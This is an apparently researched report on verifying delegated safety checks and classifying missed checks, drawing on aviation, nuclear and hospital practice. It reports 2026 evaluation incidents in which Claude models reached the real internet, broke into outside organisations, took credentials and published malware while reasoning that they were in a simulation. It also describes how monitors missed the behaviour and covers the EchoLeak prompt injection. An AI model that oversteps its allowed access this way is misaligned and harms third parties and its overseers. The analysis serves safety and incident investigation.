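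| Signed attestation | A named person vouches for the check | The person signs out of habit, or misunderstood the check |
| Submitted evidence | Someone ran a test and got this output | The output comes from an old version or a copy of the system |
| Independent verification | A second person reached the same result | The second person relied on the first |
| Audit by sample | Omissions are probably rarer than a stated limit | The fault is too rare to appear, or the list of cases is incomplete |
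| Technical gate | Work could not start without a recorded pass | The test was a poor one, or someone bypassed the gate |
| Continuous monitoring | The required condition still holds during the work | The monitor is off, or can't recognise the fault |

### Signatures and records

A signature at least gives the developer someone to question later, but it is of little use when the statement is vague, like the certificate for the uncounted wires at Clapham. An engineer who hasn't run the tests might sign "all required tests complete" through carelessness, but would have to make up details to sign "the payment system rejected the second request at 15:10, software version 41".

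Completed forms have the same weakness, since surgical teams ticked items that nobody had said aloud. Output from the test, such as the payment system's log of both refund requests, is better evidence. The firm could still send last month's log. To prevent this, the laboratory can issue a random code for the engineer to include in the test order. A log that contains the code can't be older than the code. The log should also identify the system that produced it, in case the engineer tested a copy.

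### Hold points and technical gates

Evidence that arrives after launch cannot prevent harm on the first day. Nuclear and aviation rules therefore use hold points, which are stages that work may not pass until someone has completed a specified check and someone with authority has accepted it. Under US nuclear quality rules, the documents that control the work must identify any mandatory hold points, and work may not continue past one without the consent of the plant owner's representative.

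In pipe welding, for example, a welder builds up a thick weld in layers, and the second layer hides the surface of the first from inspectors. A hold point after the first layer makes the welder wait for the inspector. Some plans use a weaker arrangement, the witness point, in which the contractor tells the inspector when the work will happen but may carry on if the inspector doesn't come. An AI developer that asks a partner to "let us know before you start" has set only a witness point.

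US airlines must list the maintenance tasks that could endanger a flight if done badly. An authorised inspector who did not do the work must inspect each one before the plane returns to service. Airlines must also have procedures that ensure a shift change does not leave any of these inspections unfinished.

The reliability of a hold point depends on the person who releases it. The inspector at Huntington released a repair that he had helped to shorten. At Boeing's factory, the inspection of the door plug never became a hold point because it depended on a removal record that nobody created.

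Anthropic requires evaluation partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation, which is the right time for a hold point. But the published version of the rule does not name anyone who must accept the result, or require the runs to wait until someone does. Anthropic came closer to a hold point with its training environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains its models. In April 2026, it froze changes to them for about a month, flagged more than 10% of them for problems, and kept the flagged ones out of training until someone had fixed and recertified them. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed the automated monitors' warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

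Software can also enforce a hold point. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can reject requests from a test environment until it has a valid pass for the current configuration, so a partner that forgets the check can't start. A developer that has released its model's weights can't enforce the check this way. This gate only confirms that a pass exists, not that the test was good. People also find ways around a gate that often blocks legitimate work. The developer should log every override, and only someone who isn't responsible for the deadline should be able to approve one.

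### Why a second checker helps less than expected

Suppose an engineer misses an open internet connection once in every 100 checks. Adding a second engineer with the same record reduces the misses to one in 10,000 only if the second is no more likely to miss the connection when the first has missed it.

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. Human Reliability (2024) describes a 2021 study by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses complied with these rules more than 90% of the time, but only 1% of administrations had a truly independent double check. The study found no significant association between mandatory double checks and medication errors. Because so few checks were independent, this result is weak evidence about how well independent checks would work. In another study that Human Reliability describes, intensive-care nurses said the ward's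 layout could make it hard to find a second checker and routine checking led to complacency.

*Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1983) describes the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which can estimate how one person's failure affects the next person's chance of failing. THERP has five levels of dependence, from zero to complete. In the table, *p* is the second checker's failure rate when working independently, and both checkers have a rate of 0.01.

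| Dependence | Chance that the second fails if the first has failed | With *p* = 0.01 | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *p* | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19*p*)/20 | 0.06 | 0.0006 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*p*)/7 | 0.15 | 0.0015 |
| High | (1 + *p*)/2 | 0.505 | 0.005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

Each formula is a weighted average. At low dependence, the second checker in effect copies the first in one case out of 20 and works independently in the other 19, which makes joint failures six times as common. At high dependence, the second checker catches only about half of the first one's misses.

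Better training for the second checker makes almost no difference at high dependence. Reducing that person's own failure rate from 0.01 to 0.001 would still leave about 50 joint failures in every 10,000 checks. Reducing the dependence from high to low instead would cut them to about six.

The exact figures deserve little trust. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports that the weights of 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2 had no documented technical basis. The handbook recommended revising them as data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than 40 years. Analysts also have to judge the level of dependence themselves, from factors such as how closely the two tasks are related and how soon one follows the other. If one analyst judges dependence to be low and another judges it to be high, their results will differ by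 a factor of more than eight.

Yang and Park tried to estimate the weights from students operating a nuclear plant simulator. For one pair of tasks, two of 15 students failed the first task and one of those two also failed the second, which implies a weight of about 50%. Across eight pairs, the estimates ranged from 20% to 100%. Each estimate rested on one or two cases in which a student failed both tasks. No pair without such a case was listed, though it would have given an estimate of zero. The same student did both tasks, so the results are a poor guide to what happens when one person checks another's work.

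Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, add that THERP's levels don't consistently cover the possible range of dependence. Because the formulas never give a failure rate below *p*, they also can't represent a second checker who notices a colleague's sloppy work and takes extra care. They are more useful as a warning against multiplying two small error rates than as a prediction.

Withholding the first checker's conclusion from the second can make the two checks less dependent. Anthropic tested something similar when it ran one of its AI monitors on the transcript in which Claude Mythos 5 published malware. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of its actions. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. But in the incident with the internal research model, the monitor probably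 detected the problem only because the model had written about the harm it caused. A developer could therefore run two monitors, only one of which is given the reasoning.

A different kind of check may also work better than adding a second person. Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019) cites advice that scanning a barcode at the bedside may be more reliable than a double check for confirming the patient, medicine and dose. An independent second person may be better at catching a wrongly programmed infusion pump or a mix-up between lines. Similarly, a script is well suited to testing every machine's internet connection, but a person has to notice if the agreed design leaves out a machine.

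### What a clean sample can show

A developer with thousands of integrators can't verify every check, but it can audit a random sample. Suppose it examines 300 deployments and finds no omissions. If the true omission rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean sample would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or just under 5%. Statisticians would therefore put the 95% upper bound on the omission rate at about 1%. For a clean sample of *n* deployments, the bound is roughly 3/*n*. A clean sample of 30 gives a bound of nearly 10%, and one of 3,000 gives about 0.1%. A single omission among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

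Rare faults require much larger samples. If a fault appears in one of every 10,000 runs, the chance of finding it at least once in 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

or less than 10%. For a 95% chance, the developer would need about 30,000 transcripts. A sample of a few hundred is better suited to common omissions, such as lenders failing to review their loan decisions.

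These calculations assume that the auditor recognises every omission in the sample and that the deployments are independent. If the auditor recognises only half of the omissions, 300 clean results support a bound of about 2%, not 1%. If all 300 deployments came from ten software firms, each of which used one procedure for all its customers, the sample would amount to about ten observations, and ten clean results support a bound of only about 26%.

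An auditor can also only sample from the cases on the list. Anthropic's search for its own incidents failed at this point.

### The transcripts that Anthropic's search missed

Anthropic meant its July search of 141,006 runs to cover every evaluation in which Claude could have reached the internet. It relied on AI agents to search the records because there were so many and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, but the agents missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access.

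Anthropic came across the missing set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation that was due to investigate the incidents. Before METR started work, Anthropic scanned the set and found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

In the fourth incident, the model's repeated attempts to abandon its task were an unusually clear warning sign. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the model accidentally disabled its own target by giving it the same network address as another machine. It tried to abandon the task, but a flaw in the evaluation's set-up prevented this, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that it tried seven more times. The model then found a way onto the internet, broke into an outside organisation's system, took credentials and read one person's personal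 information. It stopped only when it had used up its computing budget. An alarm for failed attempts to stop could have alerted someone early in the run, even if it couldn't judge whether the hacking was legitimate.

If the July search had found nothing, the formula for a clean sample would have put the incident rate below about 1 in 47,000, but only for the 141,006 runs on the list, not for the missing set. A developer can check for missing runs by counting its runs from a separate source, such as the usage records of the servers that ran the model, and explaining any difference before searching.

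Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,400 times as many as before. These included many evaluations unrelated to hacking, as well as training runs and logs from subagents, which are models given tasks by another model. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, for Claude to review. A person spending five minutes on each would have needed more than 400 working years to read them.

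The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity, though there may have been milder ones. Finding the known incidents is a useful but small test of the search, because a search that could find only half of all such incidents would still have about a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four. Anthropic could test it better by hiding several dozen staged incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds. Some should look different from the known cases, since the people who designed the search already knew what those looked like.

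### Monitoring, and what customers let developers see

Monitoring can show that a condition still holds hours after a check, but the monitor has to suit the work being monitored. Anthropic tested several monitors on the transcripts of the first three incidents. The classifiers that block hacking on its released models flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript. However, they also reacted to the test's instructions before the model had done anything, so they would stop legitimate hacking tests too.

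The classifier that blocks dangerous actions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and only 7% of the research model's. The last figure may be low because that run looked much like an ordinary exercise. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught all this behaviour, but the company built them after the incidents and knew what they had to catch.

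The developer also has to confirm that a monitor is running. It can do this by sending a harmless test message every day and treating a missing alert as a fault. The same kind of message would have exposed Anthropic's missing biological-weapons classifiers.

Commercial customers may not let a developer monitor them closely. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would keep all prompts and responses from its most capable models for 30 days, because some attacks are visible only across many sessions and accounts. Customers objected. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that many work under rules about who may see material such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, and that they wanted their own trained staff to review anything suspicious.

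Anthropic's alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, entered public beta on 23 November. The customer keeps the data in its own cloud storage and holds the encryption keys. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic's software, which the cloud provider runs, occasionally scans the data for about 15 minutes at a time. If the software finds a possible problem, it sends the customer an alert with details. It also alerts Anthropic, which can't see the conversations. The customer's security team then reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic, according to Abdullahi's *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*.

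OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system, in which OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert unless the customer chooses to share more. Images that may show child sexual abuse are an exception, and OpenAI keeps them for manual review.

Under Anthropic's system, reviewing an alert is also a delegated check. A security team that closes an alert without opening the transcripts could send Anthropic the same report as one that read them carefully. These systems do not show whether a lender's staff reviewed a loan recommendation, because that review happens in the lender's own software.

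The developer can learn something about such reviews without seeing any applicant's data. It could ask the lender how many recommendations the model made last month, how many a person reviewed, how long the typical review took and how many decisions the reviewers changed. If reviewers spent four seconds on each application and never changed a decision, the reviews are probably a formality. Longer times would be weaker evidence that the reviews were careful, because a reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else.

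### Choosing a method for two checks

The refund test is a low-stakes check, because a fault would cost a shop a few refunds. Suppose the laboratory has 2,000 customers with refund assistants, and that supplying and examining one test record takes $100 of staff time across the two companies. Examining every record would cost $200,000. A random sample of 60 would cost $6,000, and if it contained no omissions, the laboratory could be 95% confident that the omission rate was below about 5%, which is good enough for a check with such low stakes.

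The shop should see the log of both refund requests before it switches on the refund tool. The engineer can use an invented customer and order, so neither the shop nor the laboratory needs to see anyone's personal data. A second engineer and a live monitor would probably cost more than they saved.

The isolation check before a hacking evaluation needs stronger confirmation, because one overlooked connection could harm an outside organisation within hours, too soon for a later review of sampled records to prevent it. The developer should make the check a hold point and enforce it by having its servers reject the partner's requests until the developer's contact has accepted a passing result for the current configuration.

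The developer can also run the outside test server itself. The developer would then not have to rely on the partner's copy of the log to see whether any machine in the sealed environment had reached the internet. But a log with no arrivals could also mean that nobody tried to connect, so the partner should send its record of the attempts as well.

A second engineer at the partner should repeat the check without seeing the first result, using a different tool and a list of machines taken from the running system. If each engineer misses an open connection once in 100 checks, THERP's formulas suggest that both would miss it about six times in 10,000 when the dependence between their errors is low. If the second engineer only reruns the first one's script, about 50 in 10,000 is more realistic. An alarm on any traffic to an unapproved address would cover connections that open after the check.

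For a three-day evaluation with one check a day, having the second engineer spend half an hour on each check would cost $150 at $100 an hour. If the runs had to wait during the checks, they would lose about 2% of the 72 hours. The gate and the alarm might take several weeks to build, but the developer could use them for every later evaluation. Skipping these precautions could be much more disruptive, since Anthropic had to pause all its external hacking evaluations of unreleased models after the July discoveries.

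Privacy is still a concern even though no consumers are involved, because an evaluation partner may test rival developers' models in the same environment. The developer needs the configuration version, the number of machines, the test results and the network traffic from its own runs, but it doesn't need to see a competitor's. Irregular wants companies to agree in advance on how they will share evidence about incidents, such as transcripts. The contract should also cover the records of routine checks, so that the partner doesn't have to decide what it may disclose while the developer is waiting to start.

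## Investigating and classifying a missed check

When a required check is missing, investigators can start with the records that the companies agreed to keep. Suppose customers of the furniture shop begin collecting two refunds for the same sofa, and nobody at the software firm can find a result for the refund test. The payment engineer may have forgotten the test, misunderstood it, skipped it to meet a deadline or never heard of it. The firm needs to know which, because a reminder would help an engineer who forgot but not one who thought the test was a colleague's job.

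### Five steps

Before anyone repairs the fault, the firm should copy the configuration, the system prompt, the logs and the engineers' messages. Otherwise, an engineer restoring the one-refund limit may overwrite the entry that shows when a colleague switched it off. If a model took the harmful action, investigators also need the exact version of the model so that they can rerun it.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that developers and deployers store complete logs for an initial period and extend it when someone needs to investigate. They cite Anthropic's 30-day default at the time as an example. Thirty days would have been too short for the evaluation incidents, because Anthropic didn't find the January 2026 incident until August.

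Next, the investigator establishes what the documents required and who had to do it. This means finding the version of the instruction in force on the day and evidence that the right person received it. If no document assigned the test to anyone, the investigator should look at how the companies divided the work.

The investigator then reconstructs what people did, hour by hour. Reading the logs before holding the interviews is best, because people tend to fill gaps in their memory with what usually happens. An engineer who runs the refund test every week may sincerely remember running it last Thursday even if they skipped it that day.

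The investigator then asks why the omission made sense at the time, a question that the safety researcher Sidney Dekker puts at the centre of an investigation. The engineer may have seen a green "all tests passed" message and not known that it left out the refund test. The firm can change that message, whereas a finding that the engineer was careless gives it nothing to repair.

The last step is to distinguish the cause from contributing factors. A common method is to imagine the events without one factor and ask whether the harm would still have happened. For example, the engineer would have run the test if there had been no misleading message, and a colleague might have noticed that the test was missing if the launch had been later. The harm usually depends on several factors, so investigators can't use this method to decide which one to call the cause. In one well-known air accident, the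 investigators agreed on most of the facts but still disagreed about which factor was the cause.

### The missing screws of Continental Express 2574

On the evening of 10 September 1991, mechanics in Houston began replacing the rubber de-icing boots on the tail of an Embraer 120, a small airliner. The boots cover the front edges of the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the top of the tail. An inspector helping the mechanics took out the screws along the top of the right edge, then those on the left. After the shift changed, the night crew finished the right side but did no work on the left, where 47 screws were missing. The plane flew to Laredo the next morning. On the way back the left edge tore off, and all 14 people on board died.

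The night crew could have learned about the left side in several ways, but each one failed. The inspector noted in the inspectors' log that he had helped with the boots, but his replacement had already read it. The evening shift left the unfinished work off the job's work cards, and what its members said at the shift change never reached the people who finished the job. The pilots could not have noticed the missing screws from the ground, because they belonged on the upper surface of a high tail.

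The NTSB's 1992 report gave the probable cause as maintenance and inspection staff's failure to follow proper procedures. It listed management's failure to ensure compliance and the Federal Aviation Administration's weak surveillance as contributing factors. One board member, John Lauber, dissented. He wanted the probable cause to begin with management's failure to establish a corporate culture that encouraged and enforced approved procedures, and to present the mechanics' and inspectors' failures as a consequence.

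Lauber's best evidence was the number of people involved. If five people each depart from procedure independently on one night in 100, all five will do so on the same night about once in 10 billion nights. A shared cause is far more likely. That cause could have been the company's culture, but it could also have been a confusing work card or a rushed evening.

One point in the majority's favour is that the same managers were in charge on all the nights when planes left the hangar with their screws in place, so management's failings can't explain why this plane crashed and the others didn't. But those failings can explain why a crash of this kind was likely sooner or later, which is more useful to an airline that wants to prevent the next one. The majority and Lauber were to some extent answering different questions, but the NTSB's format had only one statement of probable cause, so they had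 to argue over which answer belonged in it.

### Four ways to classify the omission

James Reason, the psychologist who studied omitted steps, sorted unsafe acts by what the person intended. In a *slip*, the plan is right but attention fails, as when an engineer means to request two refunds for the same item but types a different item number the second time. A *lapse* is a failure of memory. A *mistake* is a faulty plan carried out correctly, as when an engineer relies on last month's test, wrongly believing it still applies. A *violation* is a deliberate departure from the rules. Any of these can lead to a missed check, so calling it an "omission" doesn't explain how it happened.

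The night crew at Houston made a mistake, because they released the plane wrongly believing that the left side was intact. The missing entry on the work cards was a lapse if somebody forgot it, and a violation if somebody knew it was required and left it out anyway. An investigator can't tell which it was from the blank card. If people in the hangar regularly left such entries out, Reason would have called it a routine violation, which also implicates the supervisors who tolerated it.

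Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) for American military aviation, extending Reason's work to higher levels of the organisation. Ezell and colleagues describe its four levels: unsafe acts, the preconditions for them, unsafe supervision, and organisational influences. An analyst could record the blank work card as an unsafe act, the poor communication between shifts as a precondition, the supervisors' failure to enforce the cards as unsafe supervision, and the company's tolerance of shortcuts as an organisational influence. The NTSB could have used HFACS to record both Lauber's point and the majority's, but the system does not rank them.

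Boeing's Maintenance Error Decision Aid (MEDA), which dates from the 1990s, is for airlines investigating their own maintenance errors. It starts from the assumption that mechanics don't intend to make errors. An investigator interviews the mechanic and works through a form that covers the type of error and then the contributing factors, such as instructions, tools, lighting, time pressure, supervision and communication. The form has a place for a missed inspection or test, but an investigator would first classify the 47 screws as an incomplete installation. The interview ends with the mechanic's ideas for preventing a repeat. Relying on an interview and a form makes MEDA practical for small events, though a mechanic may know little about decisions made at headquarters.

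STAMP, an accident model by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from control instead of error. In this model, a company keeps its operations safe through control actions, such as orders, permissions and inspections, and through feedback on whether they worked. A control action can fail because nobody took it, someone took it when it was unsafe, it came at the wrong time, or it stopped too soon or went on too long. In CAST, Leveson's method for applying the model to an accident, the analyst draws the whole control structure, from the hangar up to the regulator, and asks what each party was responsible for, what it believed, and why its decisions seemed reasonable.

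In the Continental Express case, the missing control action was an order to keep the plane in the hangar. Nobody gave that order because the people releasing the plane didn't know its left side was open. An analyst using CAST would then ask why the feedback failed, why managers didn't know that work cards weren't being filled in, and why the FAA's inspectors didn't find out. CAST is designed not to name a root cause, so the dispute over probable cause would not have come up.

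| Scheme | Main question | Answer for Continental Express | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | What did the person intend? | Mistake by the night crew; lapse or violation over the work cards | Better information, reminders or enforcement, depending on the label |
| HFACS | At which levels did things go wrong? | All four | Changes at each level |
| MEDA | What in the working conditions led to the error? | Chiefly poor communication between shifts | A written handover of open work |
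| CAST | Why did nobody stop the plane from leaving? | No feedback showed that the left side was open | A release that depends on a record of every opened part |

Reason's categories are quick to use and are enough for the refund test. CAST requires interviews with managers and perhaps with several companies, which is a lot of work for a case involving one sofa. However, it suits an omission that arose between two organisations, because the other schemes start with somebody's error and there may be no single person who made one.

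### Whether two analysts would agree

Companies that classify many incidents usually want to count them, for example to learn whether lapses are becoming rarer. The counts mean little if one analyst would call an incident a lapse and another would call it a violation. Researchers therefore have several coders classify the same reports and compare the results, often using kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance.

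Kappa's discount for chance agreement can be large. If two coders each label 20% of cases as violations at random, they will agree on 68% of cases. If they actually agree on 84%, they have achieved half of the possible improvement over chance, so kappa is 0.5.

Studies of HFACS disagree about how reliable it is. Olsen and Shorrock (2010) tested a version adapted for the Australian Defence Force on incident reports from an air traffic control unit. Agreement between coders was low for both the detailed codes and the broad categories, and coders who returned to the same reports months later often coded them differently. A review by Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell (2015) found acceptable agreement in most of the published studies that reported it, with better agreement when coders had more training and when the scheme stayed close to the original. Two of the three reviewers created HFACS, so they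 had a stake in the result, but their explanation fits the low agreement found with the modified Australian version.

An AI developer that wrote its own variant of HFACS should therefore expect problems at first. It could have two people separately code the first 50 missed checks, then rewrite any category they often disagree on. Even if the coders mostly agree, their codes could still be wrong, since two people can share a misconception.

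Knowing how events turned out also distorts an investigator's judgement. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that knowing an outcome makes people think it was more predictable, and that they are largely unaware of this effect. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) gave 112 anaesthetists descriptions of medical cases in two versions that differed only in whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. The share who judged the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent.

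This matters for missed checks because most do no harm. The evening shift's blank work card would have attracted little attention if someone on the night crew had glanced at the left side. An investigator can reduce the distortion by asking how people behaved on ordinary nights, or by having a colleague judge the decisions without knowing the outcome.

Dekker and others also criticise error categories themselves. "Violation" only gives the investigator's verdict a technical name, though it sounds like an explanation. It may also discourage the next engineer from admitting to a skipped test. Erik Hollnagel and colleagues add that investigators tend to find whatever their scheme has them look for, so investigators using a form with ten boxes for individual error and one for management will record a lot of individual error. But a firm that never uses the word "violation" may fail to notice that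 one team skips the test every Friday. It is safer to record the departure from procedure as a fact and leave blame to a separate process.

### Schemes for AI agents

The aviation schemes are designed for cases where the people who acted can explain themselves in an interview. When an AI agent takes the harmful action, investigators need other ways to find out why.

Ezell and colleagues divide the causes into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, including its training, its system prompt and the software that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors come from the particular task, such as an unclear request, a web page containing malicious instructions, or access to more tools than the task needs. Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or act correctly. Ezell and colleagues use these cognitive terms to describe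 behaviour and do not assume that an agent thinks like a person.

The framework also links each factor to the evidence for it. The paper's example is EchoLeak, a flaw that let a malicious email make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. Outsiders could tell from public information that Copilot's filters had failed, but not whether the model had mistaken the instructions hidden in the email for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. To find out, they would have needed the model's reasoning and Microsoft's internal logs.

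A model's written reasoning can suggest useful hypotheses about why it acted, but it may not reflect the real reason. *Model Incrimination* proposes reading the reasoning to form hypotheses, then testing them by changing the model's environment. Since nobody knows the true answer, its standard of evidence is agreement between independent experiments. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* explains why such tests are needed. A harmful action alone doesn't show that a model knowingly acted against its developer, and researchers who have looked closely at alarming behaviour have mostly found benign explanations.

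*After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, from The Decoder, summarises the questions METR published for investigators on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. METR says investigators should establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, and whether it deceived anyone or would have gone further in other circumstances. They should then ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedy would address the cause. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review this work, with the ability to run the models, search the training data and interview staff. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

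These questions are mainly about the model, and an investigator could answer most of them without finding out who should have confirmed that a test environment was sealed. The three groups in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* have a similar gap. An open connection fits under excessive access to tools, but no group covers an engineer's failure to test the connection or a contract that omitted the test.

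The EU's AI Act classifies an incident as serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to harm such as a death, serious damage to someone's health, or serious harm to property or the environment. A missed check that causes no such harm is not a serious incident, so regulators may never hear of the kind of near misses that aviation investigators learn from. To protect evidence, the Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to inform the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect a later analysis of the causes.

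Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents too, and an EU code of practice sets out how they can comply. Ezell and colleagues noted that the code's third draft called for the chain of events and a root cause analysis, but that the EU had not explained how to do the analysis. The final code, from July 2025, asks developers to include any failures of their safety measures among the causes. A missed check could therefore appear in a report if it led to a serious incident.

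### The Irregular incidents under three schemes

The table applies HFACS, CAST and the scheme for AI agents to the break-ins from Irregular's test environment. The entries are provisional because the contracts and most of the transcripts are not public.

| What happened | HFACS | CAST | Ezell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody found the open connection before the tests | Unsafe act if someone skipped an assigned test; organisational influence if nobody was assigned it | Nobody held back the start of the runs, because both companies believed the network was closed | Contextual factor: more access than the task needed |
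| The search for the fictional name missed a real domain | Unsafe act: an error in the search | A check took place, but gave false reassurance | Contextual factor: misleading information about the target |
| The prompt wrongly ruled out internet access | Precondition: poor communication between the companies | Anthropic had a false picture of the environment and passed it on to the model | System or contextual factor |
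| Models attacked real organisations | No natural category | The model acted on a false or convenient picture of its surroundings | Cognitive error, in understanding or in decision-making |
| Nobody stopped the runs | Unsafe supervision | Feedback was missing or came too late | System factor: no monitor able to intervene |

An analyst using HFACS would concentrate on the two companies and have trouble describing what the models did, since the scheme's unsafe acts are human ones. The AI scheme describes the models' behaviour in the most detail and almost leaves out the companies. CAST covers both, because a controller can be a person, a company or a piece of software. It is also the only one of the three that clearly describes the first row even if the analyst doesn't know who had the duty to test the connection.

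The HFACS label for that row depends on the unpublished contracts, so even well-trained analysts could disagree because they would have to guess at the contracts' terms.

### One underlying issue, or several incidents

Investigators have to decide how many incidents there were before they can classify them. In its August account, Irregular gave no total, but wrote that all the later public disclosures referred to "the same underlying issue" that a customer had first disclosed on 30 July, and were not materially separate incidents.

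The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who objected that "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". The distinction is sound, because one faulty network setting could explain every break-in, but each affected organisation had its own stolen credentials or compromised systems to deal with. By September, Anthropic alone had counted four incidents in seven runs. An investigator looking for the fault might reasonably count one incident. Someone estimating how often models attack outsiders should count runs, and someone checking that every victim has been told should count organisations.

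Woodward also accused Irregular of contradicting itself, because its post described internet access as relevant to many incidents at multiple organisations. This charge is weaker, because the passage concerns standards for the whole field, and other organisations, including AISI, had their own incidents that summer.

Irregular blamed the shared name on "human oversight", added that the real domain was not widely known, and warned that new domains can appear after a test has been designed. Woodward read these as a process failure, an unavoidable limitation and an accident of timing, and argued that only one could be the actual cause. The first two can both be true, since people are more likely to overlook an obscure domain. The third doesn't seem to apply, because the domain apparently existed when the engineers first searched.

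"Human oversight" is also too vague to classify. The engineer may have forgotten to look up the exact domain, which would be a lapse, or believed that searching for known companies was enough, which would be a mistake. Woodward complained that the post had no dates, no named owners for the corrective measures and no criteria for outsiders to judge them by. The Record contrasts the post with AISI's report on its own incident, which gave the models, the number and nature of the actions and the detection times.

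### How Anthropic's diagnosis changed

On 30 July, Anthropic judged its incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model during a test.) It thought that because the prompt had described the models as offline, they had arguably been reasonable to take the real systems for simulated ones. But it criticised how far Mythos 5 had gone to publish its malware. It was encouraged that its newest model, the internal research model, had stopped when it realised that its target was real.

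A month later, Anthropic described the incidents as a failure of operational security and two alignment issues. One was motivated reasoning, in which the models may have interpreted evidence in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. The other was a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic still thought the evaluation's set-up had contributed, and it listed questions it had yet to answer.

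Anthropic gave its fuller assessment on 9 September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. It now called the motivated reasoning "biased reasoning" and the second issue recklessness. It also conceded that what Claude had written did not justify the strong claims it made in July about what Claude believed.

The diagnosis of the same network fault changed because Anthropic had experimented on the models, much as *Model Incrimination* recommends. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the run one at a time, without the earlier context, and they judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such signs in only three cases, or about 1%. It could therefore read the evidence correctly, but hadn't done so while pursuing its task.

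Anthropic also restarted the run just before the model committed to publishing the malware, and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still took harmful steps in roughly 45% of reruns, about as often as before. The model stopped using its original route only when told outright that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of reruns. This is strong evidence against the July explanation, which attributed the model's behavior mainly to a false belief.

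The model's answers were unreliable in the way human witnesses' answers can be. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when Anthropic described the question as private, and in 13% otherwise.

The results for the other two models were different. Opus 4.7 had correctly recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model's decision to stop had been a hopeful sign in July, but it may have been luck, because the model carried on in most reruns.

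An Anthropic experiment bears on how to write checks. In July Anthropic thought that a clear statement of scope in the prompt would probably have kept Claude off the internet. It later inserted a reminder of the scope into the Mythos 5 run, near the harmful actions. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since. A statement at the start of a run lasting hundreds of turns may therefore be less effective than Anthropic first hoped. However, these reruns began from a record already full of misbehaviour, and a model that had read the scope at the start might never have reached that point.

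Anthropic also traced part of the problem to a training decision. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task is impossible. It chose the version without them, largely because employees found it much more usable, and its tests at the time showed only a small loss in alignment. It now considers omitting the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour, although it found no single root cause. Under HFACS, the decision would count as an organisational influence, the kind of cause that Lauber wanted to put first.

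In the final formulation, the configuration error was the "proximate cause" and exposed a second failure, misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed. Removing either failure would probably have prevented most of the harm. For an evaluation partner, the network is still the place to start, because the partner can't retrain the model.

The September diagnosis deserves more trust than the July one, partly because it reflects worse on Anthropic's product than an operational failure in a partner's environment would have. But Anthropic chose the experiments, relied heavily on other AI models to grade the results, and published only some of the transcripts.

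### METR's investigation

Anthropic has hired METR to investigate independently. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with METR. The first term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. If it began when Anthropic announced the agreement, it would have ended in early November.

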